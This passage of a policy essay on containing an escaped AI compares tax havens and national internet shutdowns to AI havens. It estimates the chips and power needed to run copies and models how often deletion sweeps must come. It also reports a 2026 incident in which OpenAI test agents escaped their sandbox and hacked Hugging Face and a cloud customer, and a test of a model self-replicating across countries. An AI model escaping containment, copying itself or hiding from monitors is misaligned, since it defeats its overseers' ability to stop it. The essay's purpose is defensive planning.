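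Evasion fell a great deal even though one of the world's largest financial centres stayed out. Hidden money can move, but unlike a virus it doesn't reproduce, so one hold-out doesn't undo the gains elsewhere. If evaders have moved a fifth of it to the United States, the other four-fifths can still be taxed. But closing a few havens achieves almost nothing when moving money is cheap and many others remain open, as in 2009.

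### States that can ignore a list

Critics say the lists spare powerful states. The EU list can include only countries and territories outside the EU, according to the Council of the EU's *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes*. Johannesen and Zucman classed Austria, Belgium, Cyprus and Luxembourg as havens, but these EU members cannot be listed. The list includes three American territories but not the United States. FATF has been less protective of its members, grey-listing Greece in 2010 and threatening to suspend Turkey for moving too slowly.

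FATF also judges countries mainly by their rules and how well they apply them, so it can overlook the places where most money is laundered. A financial centre that handles 100 units of money, 1% of it criminal, launders twice as much as one that handles 5 units, 10% of it criminal. Meanwhile, banks may stop serving a small, poor country that they find too much trouble, and its people then struggle to receive money from relatives abroad.

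Governments can also comply only on paper. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, and these did nothing for the countries losing tax. In field experiments, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers with obvious signs of criminal links and found many firms willing to serve them, including in the richest countries. FATF's latest round of reviews, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether laws work in practice. Nobody has good figures for how much money criminals launder, so it is hard to tell whether the new laws have reduced it.

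Iran and North Korea have stayed on the black list despite the harshest measures FATF can recommend. American and UN sanctions had already cut both countries off from most foreign banks, so blacklisting does them little further harm. Iran did respond when it had something to gain. In 2016, soon after a nuclear agreement had lifted many sanctions, it promised FATF that it would make reforms, and FATF suspended its countermeasures. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran never completed the reforms, and FATF brought the countermeasures back in 2020.

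Market pressure works only if a haven depends on access that other countries control and has some prospect of keeping or regaining it. Monaco and Panama rely partly on foreign money and could not easily do without foreign banks. The United States is in the opposite position, since almost every large bank needs dollars. A country that has to import its AI chips might be open to similar pressure from its suppliers. Other countries' control can also weaken over time. North Korea, for example, can move stolen cryptocurrency without a bank until its helpers convert it into ordinary money.

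## National internet isolation as quarantine and as shelter

In the past two years, the governments of Iran and Afghanistan have cut their countries off from the internet, and Russia's has cut off mobile users. If something harmful were spreading through networks, a disconnected country might be hard for it to enter, but if it were already there, people outside might be unable to find or remove it.

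### How a government disconnects a country

Governments can isolate a national internet most easily where few companies carry traffic across the border. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes two gateways in Iran, one run by a state-owned carrier that handles most of the traffic and the other by a research institute, mainly for universities.

The bluntest method is to withdraw the country's routes. If a country's carriers stop announcing its addresses to other networks, nobody abroad has a path to them. Egypt did this in January 2011, and Iran relied mainly on it in November 2019. Withdrawing routes also cuts off officials, banks and others the government wants to keep connected.

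Iran has since left most of its routes in place and filtered the traffic instead. One kind of filter intercepts browsers' name lookups and, if the site is banned, returns the address of a page with a notice of the ban. Other filters look for banned names in a connection's opening messages and cut the connection if they find one.

Censors who ban particular sites have to keep finding new ones. With an allowed-site list, they block everything except what they have approved, so a new tool for evading censorship fails by default. They can also exempt chosen people, such as the Iranians whose "white SIM cards" let them use the whole internet during a shutdown.

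Outsiders can often tell which method a government has used by comparing its announced routes with the share of its networks that answer test messages. In Afghanistan in 2025, the two fell together, and IODA's *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025) reports that the response to test messages dropped below 5%. In Iran in January 2026, the response dropped to about 3%, but about 98% of the country's address space still had routes.

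### How many links a government would have to cut

In 2012 the network-monitoring company Renesys counted the companies in each country that had direct connections to foreign carriers. The last column below is illustrative and assumes each company has a 95% chance of obeying an order to disconnect at once.

| Companies with foreign links | Countries and territories | Examples | Chance that all obey |
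|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 61 | Syria, Turkmenistan | 90% or more |
| 3 to 9 | 72 | Iran, Pakistan | 63% to 86% |
| 10 to 40 | 58 | China, India | 13% to 60% |
| More than 40 | 32 | United States, Netherlands | Under 13% |

One company that stays connected is enough to keep the country online, just as one carrier is enough to keep a bulletproof host online. The counts are old, though, and they overstate the difficulty of cutting a country off where the state controls the companies, as Aceto and colleagues say it does with all of Iran's major operators.

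Russia had too many foreign internet links to isolate itself by closing a few gateways. Its 2019 "sovereign internet" law required carriers to install state-controlled filtering equipment in their networks, so the government can block traffic without getting each company to cut its foreign links.

### Recent shutdowns

Iran began restricting internet access on 13 June 2025, at the start of a twelve-day war with Israel. The Internet Society's *Limited internet in Iran* reports that the restrictions lasted 11 days and 22 hours, with a near-total shutdown from 18 to 21 June. International traffic fell by about 90%.

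On 8 January 2026, during mass protests, the authorities cut internet traffic almost to zero in a little over two hours. They also switched off much of the domestic network and landline service. Partial access returned after about 20 days, with traffic at a quarter of its earlier level.

A longer shutdown, lasting 88 days, started on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Traffic fell by more than 98%, according to Cloudflare figures in Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026), and this time domestic services kept running with little disruption. Before it ended, the monitoring group NetBlocks called it the longest nationwide outage recorded in any country, SBS (2026) reported. Together the two shutdowns covered about 108 of the first 146 days of the year.

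The reopening on 26 May was partial. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that device connectivity had returned to 86% of its pre-shutdown level, but traffic to only about 40%. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) puts traffic at about 60% two days later and argues that the authorities were deliberately holding it down. The head of the state carrier said that recovery takes several days after such a long disruption, which could explain part of the gap.

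In mid-September 2025, the Taliban began cutting fibre-optic service in Afghanistan to "prevent immorality". As many as 15 provinces lost it, according to Cloudflare's *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*. Kentik (2025), a network-monitoring company, interprets "immorality" as a reference to online education for women and girls. On 29 September the Taliban cut off the whole country, including mobile service. They restored service after 48 hours without an official explanation, according to CADE's *Internet restored in Afghanistan after 48-hour shutdown* (2025).

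Russia's internet shutdowns mostly affect mobile service, often one region at a time, and officials say they stop Ukrainian drones from using the phone network. During a shutdown, phones can reach only services on an approved list. Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026) reports that the list has more than 900 services, including the search company Yandex, online shops and the state services portal. The digital minister said in November that the list had nearly reached the limit of what phone operators could technically handle. Vedomosti's *Как прошли три дня ограничений мобильного интернета* (2026) describes how subscribers and businesses adapted to a three-day restriction in late October.

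### Costs and the length of a shutdown

Iran's communications minister said that the shutdown was costing the economy $35.7 million a day, according to the Wikipedia article *2026 Internet blackout in Iran*. At that rate, 88 days would cost about $3.1 billion. In a national survey that Filterwatch cites, 47.5% of respondents reported harm to businesses or lost income, and only 8.2% wanted to keep the restrictions as they were. In Afghanistan, a two-day shutdown halted banks, airports and schools.

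These costs limit how long a government can keep a country disconnected. Allowlists relax that limit by keeping online the users whose complaints matter most to the government. Chatham House's *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) suggests that dividing users this way may let Iran deny service to everyone else for longer.

### What still gets through

Some of the remaining traffic in Iran was government-approved. Besides white SIM cards, the government sold a "Pro Internet" plan to businesses that could prove their identity, at about $0.05 a gigabyte, or $0.25 for sites it normally blocks. The plan began with only 500 users.

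Other traffic went by satellite. Iranians had thousands of smuggled Starlink terminals, and some owners shared their connection with friends over the domestic network. Filterwatch thinks this sharing could multiply a terminal's reach by up to 20. The price of a terminal roughly doubled in a month, to as much as $4,000. Foreign phone networks also reach across borders, and North Koreans living near China have long used smuggled phones on Chinese networks.

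Bitcoin activity in Iran recovered to more than 75% of its usual level while internet traffic was below 1% of normal, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). The data can't be used to identify who was behind it. A Bitcoin transaction is only a few hundred bytes, so a tiny fraction of normal traffic could carry many of them.

Russia's allowed list has a different weakness. Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that allowed sites have carried banned content and advertisements for VPNs, which disguise where a user is connecting to. The ministry has told hosting companies to move allowed sites into separate blocks of addresses, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). Presumably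 other sites had been sharing their addresses.

### Isolation as quarantine

Cutting a country off reduces arrivals but does not change R inside it, much like vaccinating travellers against polio. Suppose a program spreading by network would take an hour, on average, to establish itself in a country. If a shutdown blocks 98% of its attempts at random, the average wait becomes 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 times as long, or about two days. An adaptive program would get in sooner by looking for the links that still work.

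A shutdown also has to come early enough. Within about ten minutes of its release in January 2003, the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers it could reach. Iran's carriers needed two hours to carry out their shutdown, not counting the time officials took to decide. A leading AI model's weights take up about a terabyte, so they would spread more slowly than Slammer, but even a small leak would be enough to let them in. At 100 megabits a second, a plausible speed for a single satellite terminal, a terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer. One terminal could have brought in about 95 copies during Iran's 88-day shutdown.

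Malware can also enter without any network. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, reached the computers controlling uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran even though they had no internet connection, almost certainly on a portable drive. It spread far beyond its target, to about 100,000 computers worldwide by one count. Stuxnet was small enough to go unnoticed on such a drive, but someone would probably have to carry in an AI's weights deliberately.

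Quarantine also keeps out software fixes and security warnings, and administrators who can't get them stay vulnerable to any threat already inside the country's network. Iranians regained access to the Google and Apple app stores only as the shutdown ended, although domestic sites offered some software.

Iran's experience is only weak evidence on whether isolation stops attacks. In June 2025 hackers disabled a state bank and robbed a cryptocurrency exchange while partial restrictions were in force, before the near-total shutdown began. On 18 May 2026, with a shutdown still in force, the communications minister said that some 500 communications sites had come under attack during the war. Filterwatch takes this to mean cyberattacks and asks what the shutdown had protected. But Iran was also being bombed, and the minister may have meant strikes on masts and telephone exchanges.

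### Isolation as shelter

A domestic network that works on its own can keep hosting what outsiders want removed. During the 2026 war, Iranians still had domestic search engines, maps, video sites, messaging apps and government services. Even DeltaChat, an independent, decentralised messaging app with servers inside the country, survived, and Filterwatch estimates that it had around a million active accounts there. Foreign carriers can isolate a bulletproof host by refusing its traffic, but that doesn't affect a service whose users are all on the same domestic network.

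Isolation also hides a country's machines from outsiders. Researchers normally find infected or badly protected machines by sending test messages to addresses across the internet, but in January only about 3% of Iran's networks responded. Surveillance would have failed much as it did for polio in Borno, and nobody abroad could have certified that Iran was free of infection.

Very little would spread from a completely sealed country. Its neighbours might reasonably prefer that to an open haven, but it would only suppress the threat, since whatever survived inside could spread again when the country reconnected. Selective isolation is worse for them because a government could give favoured hackers access to the global internet while leaving foreign investigators little view of the domestic network. Iran has already used a similar arrangement for its media. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation*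 (2026) says that media networks tied to the Revolutionary Guards kept their access while most people had only the domestic network.

### Could everyone shut down the internet at once?

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, considers a worldwide shutdown as an emergency measure. He assumes that an AI outside human control has spread across the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He looks only at what the United States might do alone and at short notice.

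One option is to make the largest carriers withdraw their routes. Washington would need to control nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also set up other routes through systems it controlled.

Vermeer finds name lookups easier to attack, since they depend on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But other servers keep copies of the root records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day if the root servers went down. An AI could also avoid lookups by using numerical addresses.

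The third option is to disconnect the physical links. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks meet to swap traffic, and key groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. The rest could still flow through more than a thousand smaller exchange points, satellites and the private lines of large internet companies. Disconnecting everything would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly all governments would have to agree.

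All three would do enormous damage, since payments, public safety and much else depend on the internet. Even if they worked, they would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and delete the copies without using the internet to coordinate.

Vermeer deliberately leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, as well as local measures such as dividing up networks or cutting power to particular data centres. He also sets aside strikes on power and computing facilities because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. His two other global options are nuclear electromagnetic pulses and specialised AI tools.

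Vermeer assumes that the United States acts alone, which also excludes a shutdown in which each government closes its own border. He says that planning before a crisis could make coordinated national responses possible, and Iran and Afghanistan show that some governments can cut off their countries within hours. But most of the countries that could do it fastest have few data centres able to run a large AI. The main exception is China, whose filters broke most encrypted web connections with the outside world for 74 minutes in August 2025. The United States has far more computing power and far more companies to command, and closing its border would not stop copies already running in its own data centres from spreading between them.

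## Where an escaped AI could run out of reach

Each running copy of an AI runs on specific machines, which are in some country and have an owner. Whether an escaped AI could find a haven depends on where suitable machines are and who is able and willing to switch them off.

### What a copy needs

An escaped copy of an AI needs its weights, some suitable chips, electricity, a network link and a way to pay for them. The AI researcher Peter Barnett writes that a leading model may require 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips to train but can then run on only a few.

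The number of chips needed to run a model depends largely on memory, because the model's weights normally sit in the chips' own memory while it runs. Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a standard unit, holds 80 gigabytes, so the terabyte of weights in one of the largest open models would fill 12.5 of them. Operators usually install these chips in servers of eight, so one copy would take two servers, or 16 chips. Newer chips hold more and compressed weights take up less, so the number could be smaller.

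Two servers with 16 H100 chips between them would use roughly 11 kilowatts, as much as four electric kettles. This estimate is based on The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which reports that computing capacity equal to 15 million H100s requires over 10 gigawatts, or about two-thirds of a kilowatt per chip. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, renting the servers would cost about $1,150 a day. An AI could try to earn or steal that money, or avoid paying by breaking into somebody else's servers, though the owner might notice.

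*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model copied itself across machines in four countries in under three hours.

A dormant copy needs none of this, only a disk in a drawer.

A haven for running copies of an escaped AI could be as small as one room, because two servers could sustain a copy until they broke down. Measles dies out in small countries because it runs out of people to infect, but a running AI doesn't use up its chips.

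### Where the chips are

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up there, about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, and the remaining 18% in all other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says that only 32 countries host the kind of data centre that advanced AI development requires, while more than 150 have none.

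Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The distribution of compute is changing, though. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil that would together draw almost 24 gigawatts. Developers may not finish all of them, but the forecast still puts the share of capacity outside the United States, China and Europe at around 11% by the end of the decade.

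The figures for China are the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their count of Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because so little is public. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing capacity equal to 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total includes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which foreign operators can switch off.

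### Who can switch a machine off

Several parties can usually stop a particular machine. The cloud company can end the customer's session, the landlord or power company can cut the electricity, and the government of the territory can send police. The cloud company's home government may also have legal power over the company. If an escaped AI were renting servers in Malaysia from an American company, both the Malaysian and American governments could probably get them shut down.

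Any one party with power over a copy's machines can stop it, so a copy is out of reach only if none of those parties will act or if nobody knows it is there. Eradication is still a weakest-link problem, because it fails if a single copy is out of reach.

Outsiders can easily overestimate a government's control. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare where AI supply-chain companies have their headquarters with where they operate. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, but four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither the location of a company's headquarters nor that of its plant is enough on its own to establish government control.

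Foreign governments have the least influence over machines that a Chinese company owns and runs inside China, where only the company and the Chinese authorities can act.

### Chips that left the records

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have been evading the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in computing capacity equal to about 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly 3% of the world's total capacity and a third of China's.

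Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for errors and for chips that never reached China, then scaled up the result on the assumption that perhaps a quarter of diversion comes to light. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each one sells. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. The estimates overlap a good deal, but both rely on guesses about the amount of undetected smuggling.

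In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. In another case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that chips also reach China through purchases by universities.

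Smuggled chips in China are not automatically a haven for an escaped AI, because smuggling mainly makes them harder to locate for everyone but the Chinese authorities. Selling them is legal there, and reporters found dozens of shops offering them, so the police could presumably trace many of the buyers. Beijing can also keep chips out when it wants to. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

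The table shows how many copies these chip stocks could run at 16 chips per copy. It is only a rough guide, because H100-equivalents measure speed rather than memory, and other users already occupy most of the chips.

| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Copies it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, from Stanford HAI | 17.1 million | about 1,070,000 |
| Available to China, including rented chips abroad | 2.8 million | 175,000 |
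| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | about 41,000 |
| One ten-thousandth of the world's chips | 1,710 | about 107 |

### Which places could become havens

Territory that governments have lost control of is probably the smallest part of the problem. Regions at war seldom have reliable electricity, and few companies would put expensive chips there. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin, 2026), modelled trade in AI computing among 85 countries. Production costs differed by only 12% to 20%, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price. Even modest worries about regulation, financing or trust can therefore outweigh cheap power. A lawless province is unlikely to hold many AI chips for these reasons, though it might hold a few, and copies of the AI could be stored on disks anywhere.

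Indifference is more likely to be a problem. A government that finds a few copies of an escaped AI running in a university's computer room may see no victims at home and have more urgent work for its police. Outsiders could often persuade it to act by offering technical help or explaining the danger.

Some governments might shelter copies for money. At $3 an hour per chip, 100 copies would bring in about $42 million a year in rent. That could tempt a small, poor state, as licence fees tempted Nauru, and a bulletproof hosting company would want the money whatever its government thought. The countries building the largest data centres have more to lose, because they depend on foreign chips and customers. Lokshin's model suggests that those customers would leave if they stopped trusting the host country.

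A government's own facilities are the hardest to search. Intelligence and military data centres may hold many chips, and foreign inspectors can't enter them. An escaped AI could break into one without the government knowing. A government that discovered this might keep quiet out of embarrassment, as Somali officials did about smallpox cases, or because it hoped to use the copies of the AI.

Iran, North Korea and Russia must have a small share of the world's AI chips, since they divide the remaining 18% with Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf states and the rest of the world. But even 0.1% of the world's chips could run about 1,000 copies of the AI. China matters most because it has by far the largest stock outside the United States. But it also has capable police and tight control over its networks, so copies could probably survive there for long only if the authorities failed to find them or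 chose to leave them alone.

### Who could stop OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents running on models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also took over a program that a customer was running at a New York cloud company, which *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) identifies as Modal Labs.

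The agents were acting on other companies' machines, but the models deciding what to do ran on OpenAI's. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It could not stop the models, but OpenAI could. This was not an escaped AI, because its developer was still running it.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents well before it did. According to its technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test run could continue. The agents began the activity that led to the break-in on 8 July. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day it linked them to the break-in at Hugging Face. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible and locked away their weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from that family that was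 still running.

OpenAI owned the weights and had full authority over its own research systems, yet it took six days to find that last version. If the agents had copied the weights to a server abroad, OpenAI would have had to find the server and then get help from its owner or the local police.

### Barnett's argument about hidden chips

Barnett mainly examines how governments could restrain AI development. In the scheme he analyses, they would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and prohibit training runs above a certain size. He thinks other governments might manage a few states that refused to take part, but that tracking could become infeasible if those states held enough untracked chips.

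Barnett argues that each government needs to be confident that its rivals are also holding back. Even an honest government has to prove to the others that its territory contains no significant hidden stock of chips. Smuggled chips make this harder because they lack the sales and financial records that investigators would normally follow. States that expect a ban may also stockpile chips in advance. Barnett admits that nobody knows exactly how much untracked hardware would be too much.

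A hidden stock of chips has to be large to matter for training, but an escaped AI has already been trained and might need only 16 chips to run. If governments tracked 99.99% of the world's chips, the rest could still run about 100 copies. Barnett recognises that containing a dangerous model would mean monitoring even small clusters, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. He concludes that it would be far cheaper never to train such a model.

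The threat from the remaining copies depends on what they can do. A hundred copies of a mediocre system would mostly be a nuisance, and governments could reasonably settle for suppressing them. Barnett is worried about models that could cause a catastrophe or help build others that could.

### Files nobody can prove are gone

Deleting a model is difficult even for a developer that wants to. Barnett explains that training normally involves many copies of the weights on different chips, and that developers save more versions along the way. Someone could also extract the weights by measuring the hardware's physical signals while it runs. Developers would find this easier than outsiders, so other governments could not simply rely on a developer's claim that it had kept no copy.

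Suppose a model exists in 1,000 copies and searchers have a 99.9% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find them all is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In practice, they would not know how many copies to look for, especially if the AI had been copying itself.

Smallpox searchers could look for rashes and pockmarks, but a stored copy of an AI gives no outward sign. It can also remain usable for years. Smallpox was certified as eradicated after two years without a known case, but two years without a running copy of an AI would be weak evidence that no stored copies remained.

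But a dormant copy can't do anything until a person or program loads it onto suitable chips. Governments that could not find every copy might still be able to monitor the chips.

### Whether control of the chip supply could close a haven

There is good reason to think governments could control AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and only a few companies supply the advanced memory and manufacturing equipment. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that adding production capacity takes years. A non-cooperating country could not easily replace chips that the rest of the world refused to sell it.

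China is a partial exception, since Huawei makes AI chips there. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

Large sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The method would not detect a pair of servers that use as much power as four kettles.

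Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated the tools governments would need. They saw no technological obstacle to tracking shipments from manufacturers, inspecting data centres or verifiably shutting down chip factories. They gave their lowest rating, for technology without working prototypes, to chips that could securely report their own location and to models that run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen weights much less useful. The tools ready in 2025 could therefore follow new chips and inspect known sites, but would do less to find chips that smugglers had already scattered.

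Chips also age, and they need spare parts and technicians. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that worldwide capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a stock of chips that made up 3% of the world's capacity when new supplies stopped would make up less than 0.3% two years later. The AI copies running on those chips would face defenders with far more computing power than before.

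The stock of chips would shrink much more slowly. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 660,000 chips would fall to about 390,000 after five years and 230,000 after ten. Those 230,000 could still run about 14,000 copies. Cutting off supply could make a haven much weaker within a few years but would not clear it of copies for decades.

Better software could offset the limits of a haven's old chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If running such a model also takes less hardware over time, the same chips could support more copies or more capable models. Eventually a dangerous model might run on a single gaming computer, and tracking AI chips would no longer be enough.

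## How much cooperation removing an escaped AI would take

Suppose an AI has escaped and its copies double at a steady rate. Defenders periodically sweep every machine they can reach and delete the copies they find. The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody knows how fast an escaped AI would spread or how many copies a sweep would find.

### How often defenders would have to sweep

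If each sweep deletes 95% of the copies, one in 20 survives. The population shrinks over time only if

0.05 × 2ⁿ < 1

where n is the number of doublings between sweeps. That gives n < log₂ 20, or about 4.3.

If each sweep deletes 95% of copies and there is a sweep every three doublings, each cycle multiplies the number of copies by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. Starting from 100,000 copies, the expected number falls below one after 13 sweeps. With a sweep every five doublings, each cycle multiplies the number by 0.05 × 32 = 1.6, so the number of copies grows despite the sweeps.

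If 1% of the copies are in a haven that nobody can sweep, defenders could delete every other copy and the population could still return to its old size in about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100).

| Doubling time | Longest safe gap between 95% sweeps | Time to return from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 13 hours | 20 hours |
| 1 day | 4.3 days | 6.6 days |
| 1 week | 30 days | 47 days |
| 30 days | 130 days | 199 days |

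A request for legal assistance between governments commonly takes six to 24 months, which is too slow for every case in the table. Even if the reply came in six months, removal could succeed only if the copies took more than 42 days to double.

The example may be too pessimistic about regrowth. The chips that copies can get limit their number, and after a sweep the owners of cleaned machines would presumably fix the weaknesses that had let the AI in. Copies leaving the haven would then spread poorly, like polio brought into a well-vaccinated country. If each copy led to an average of 0.3 further copies, ten arrivals a day would mean about 14 new copies a day outside the haven, including the arrivals. Defenders could tolerate that if each copy did little harm.

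The example is also too optimistic about sweeps. The copies that survive the first sweep are the best hidden, so the second will probably find a smaller share of them. If the second finds only half, it has to come within one doubling time of the first to leave fewer copies than the first did.

### Three aims and the coalitions they need

How many governments have to cooperate depends on the goal. In the terms used for diseases, removing the copies from law-abiding cloud companies resembles elimination, holding the rest to a harmless level is suppression, and removing every copy is eradication.

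| Aim | Who must cooperate | How fast | Inspection needed | Nearest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove copies from law-abiding clouds | The developer, the large cloud companies and their governments, above all the United States | Hours to days | Companies check their own customers' activity | Dutch police seizing the servers of the host CrazyRDP |
| Hold the rest to a harmless level | Also chip makers, network carriers and preferably China | Days for each new outbreak, with no end date | Chip counts and visits to known data centres | The EU's vaccination belt against fox rabies |
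| Remove every copy | Every government with suitable chips, or a stored copy, on its territory | Faster than the copies double, then years of searching | Access to military sites, and a way to prove that a file is gone | Smallpox eradication |

The first aim needs the fewest participants, since five American companies hold about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. Their main difficulty would be recognising the copies. An escaped AI that pays for its computing looks like any other customer, and a company can't easily tell what a chip is doing from outside measurements such as its power use. The company may have to inspect customers' code, and some customers would have good reasons to refuse.

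The second aim makes sense only if the remaining copies can do little harm. If a single copy could help somebody build a biological weapon, no number of copies above zero would be harmless, and governments would need the third aim whether or not they could achieve it.

The number of governments matters a good deal because the last aim fails if any one of them doesn't do its part. If each government is 90% likely to do its part, independently of the others, there is an 81% chance that two governments both will, but only about a 3% chance that all 32 countries with advanced AI data centres will.

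### What governments have prepared

Governments haven't agreed on when an escape would count as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found no common framework for analysing such incidents and no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. AI developers' safety frameworks also differed on when to escalate. Early warning depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, which get little independent checking, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

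The report warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of enough resources before anyone notices. It recommends a shared definition of loss of control, regular drills, tracking of computing power and possibly mandatory incident reporting.

RAND's exercise on a rogue-AI cyberattack gives some idea of how officials might react. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with about 50 participants in all. Each two-hour run had two stages. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

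In the first stage, participants wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

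Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Participants in all four runs also wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. They said the United States had neither a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems nor the means to carry one out.

About a third of the participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All of them played Americans, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would respond to a request for help. But the week of uncertainty was realistic. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI didn't connect the break-in with its own tests until seven days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access. It took that long even though both were private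 companies with no military rivalry and OpenAI still had its records.

The United States also could not count on acting alone. Vermeer concludes that none of three extreme options is likely to be reliable. Besides a worldwide internet shutdown, he considered detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics below. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take roughly 150 detonations, and ordinary building materials would protect many of the computers. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate.

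The third option is to release AI tools against the escaped AI. One kind would multiply and use up the computing power the escaped AI needs, while another would hunt down its copies and delete them. The hunters could run on whole data centres, whereas the escaped AI might have to scavenge for machines. But an AI independent enough to win such a contest might also be hard to control. Hunters could in principle enter a haven without its government's permission, which would make them useful against hold-outs, but that government would probably see them as a foreign cyberattack.

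Vermeer thinks the tools are somewhat more promising than the other two options, though still highly speculative. He wants governments to plan ahead and to put the most effort into preventing an escape. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by three authors at Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls for dedicated response teams with resources already in place. It also suggests studying rogue AI on a computer with no outside connections and keeping defensive plans out of the text companies use to train AI.

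### What governments have agreed

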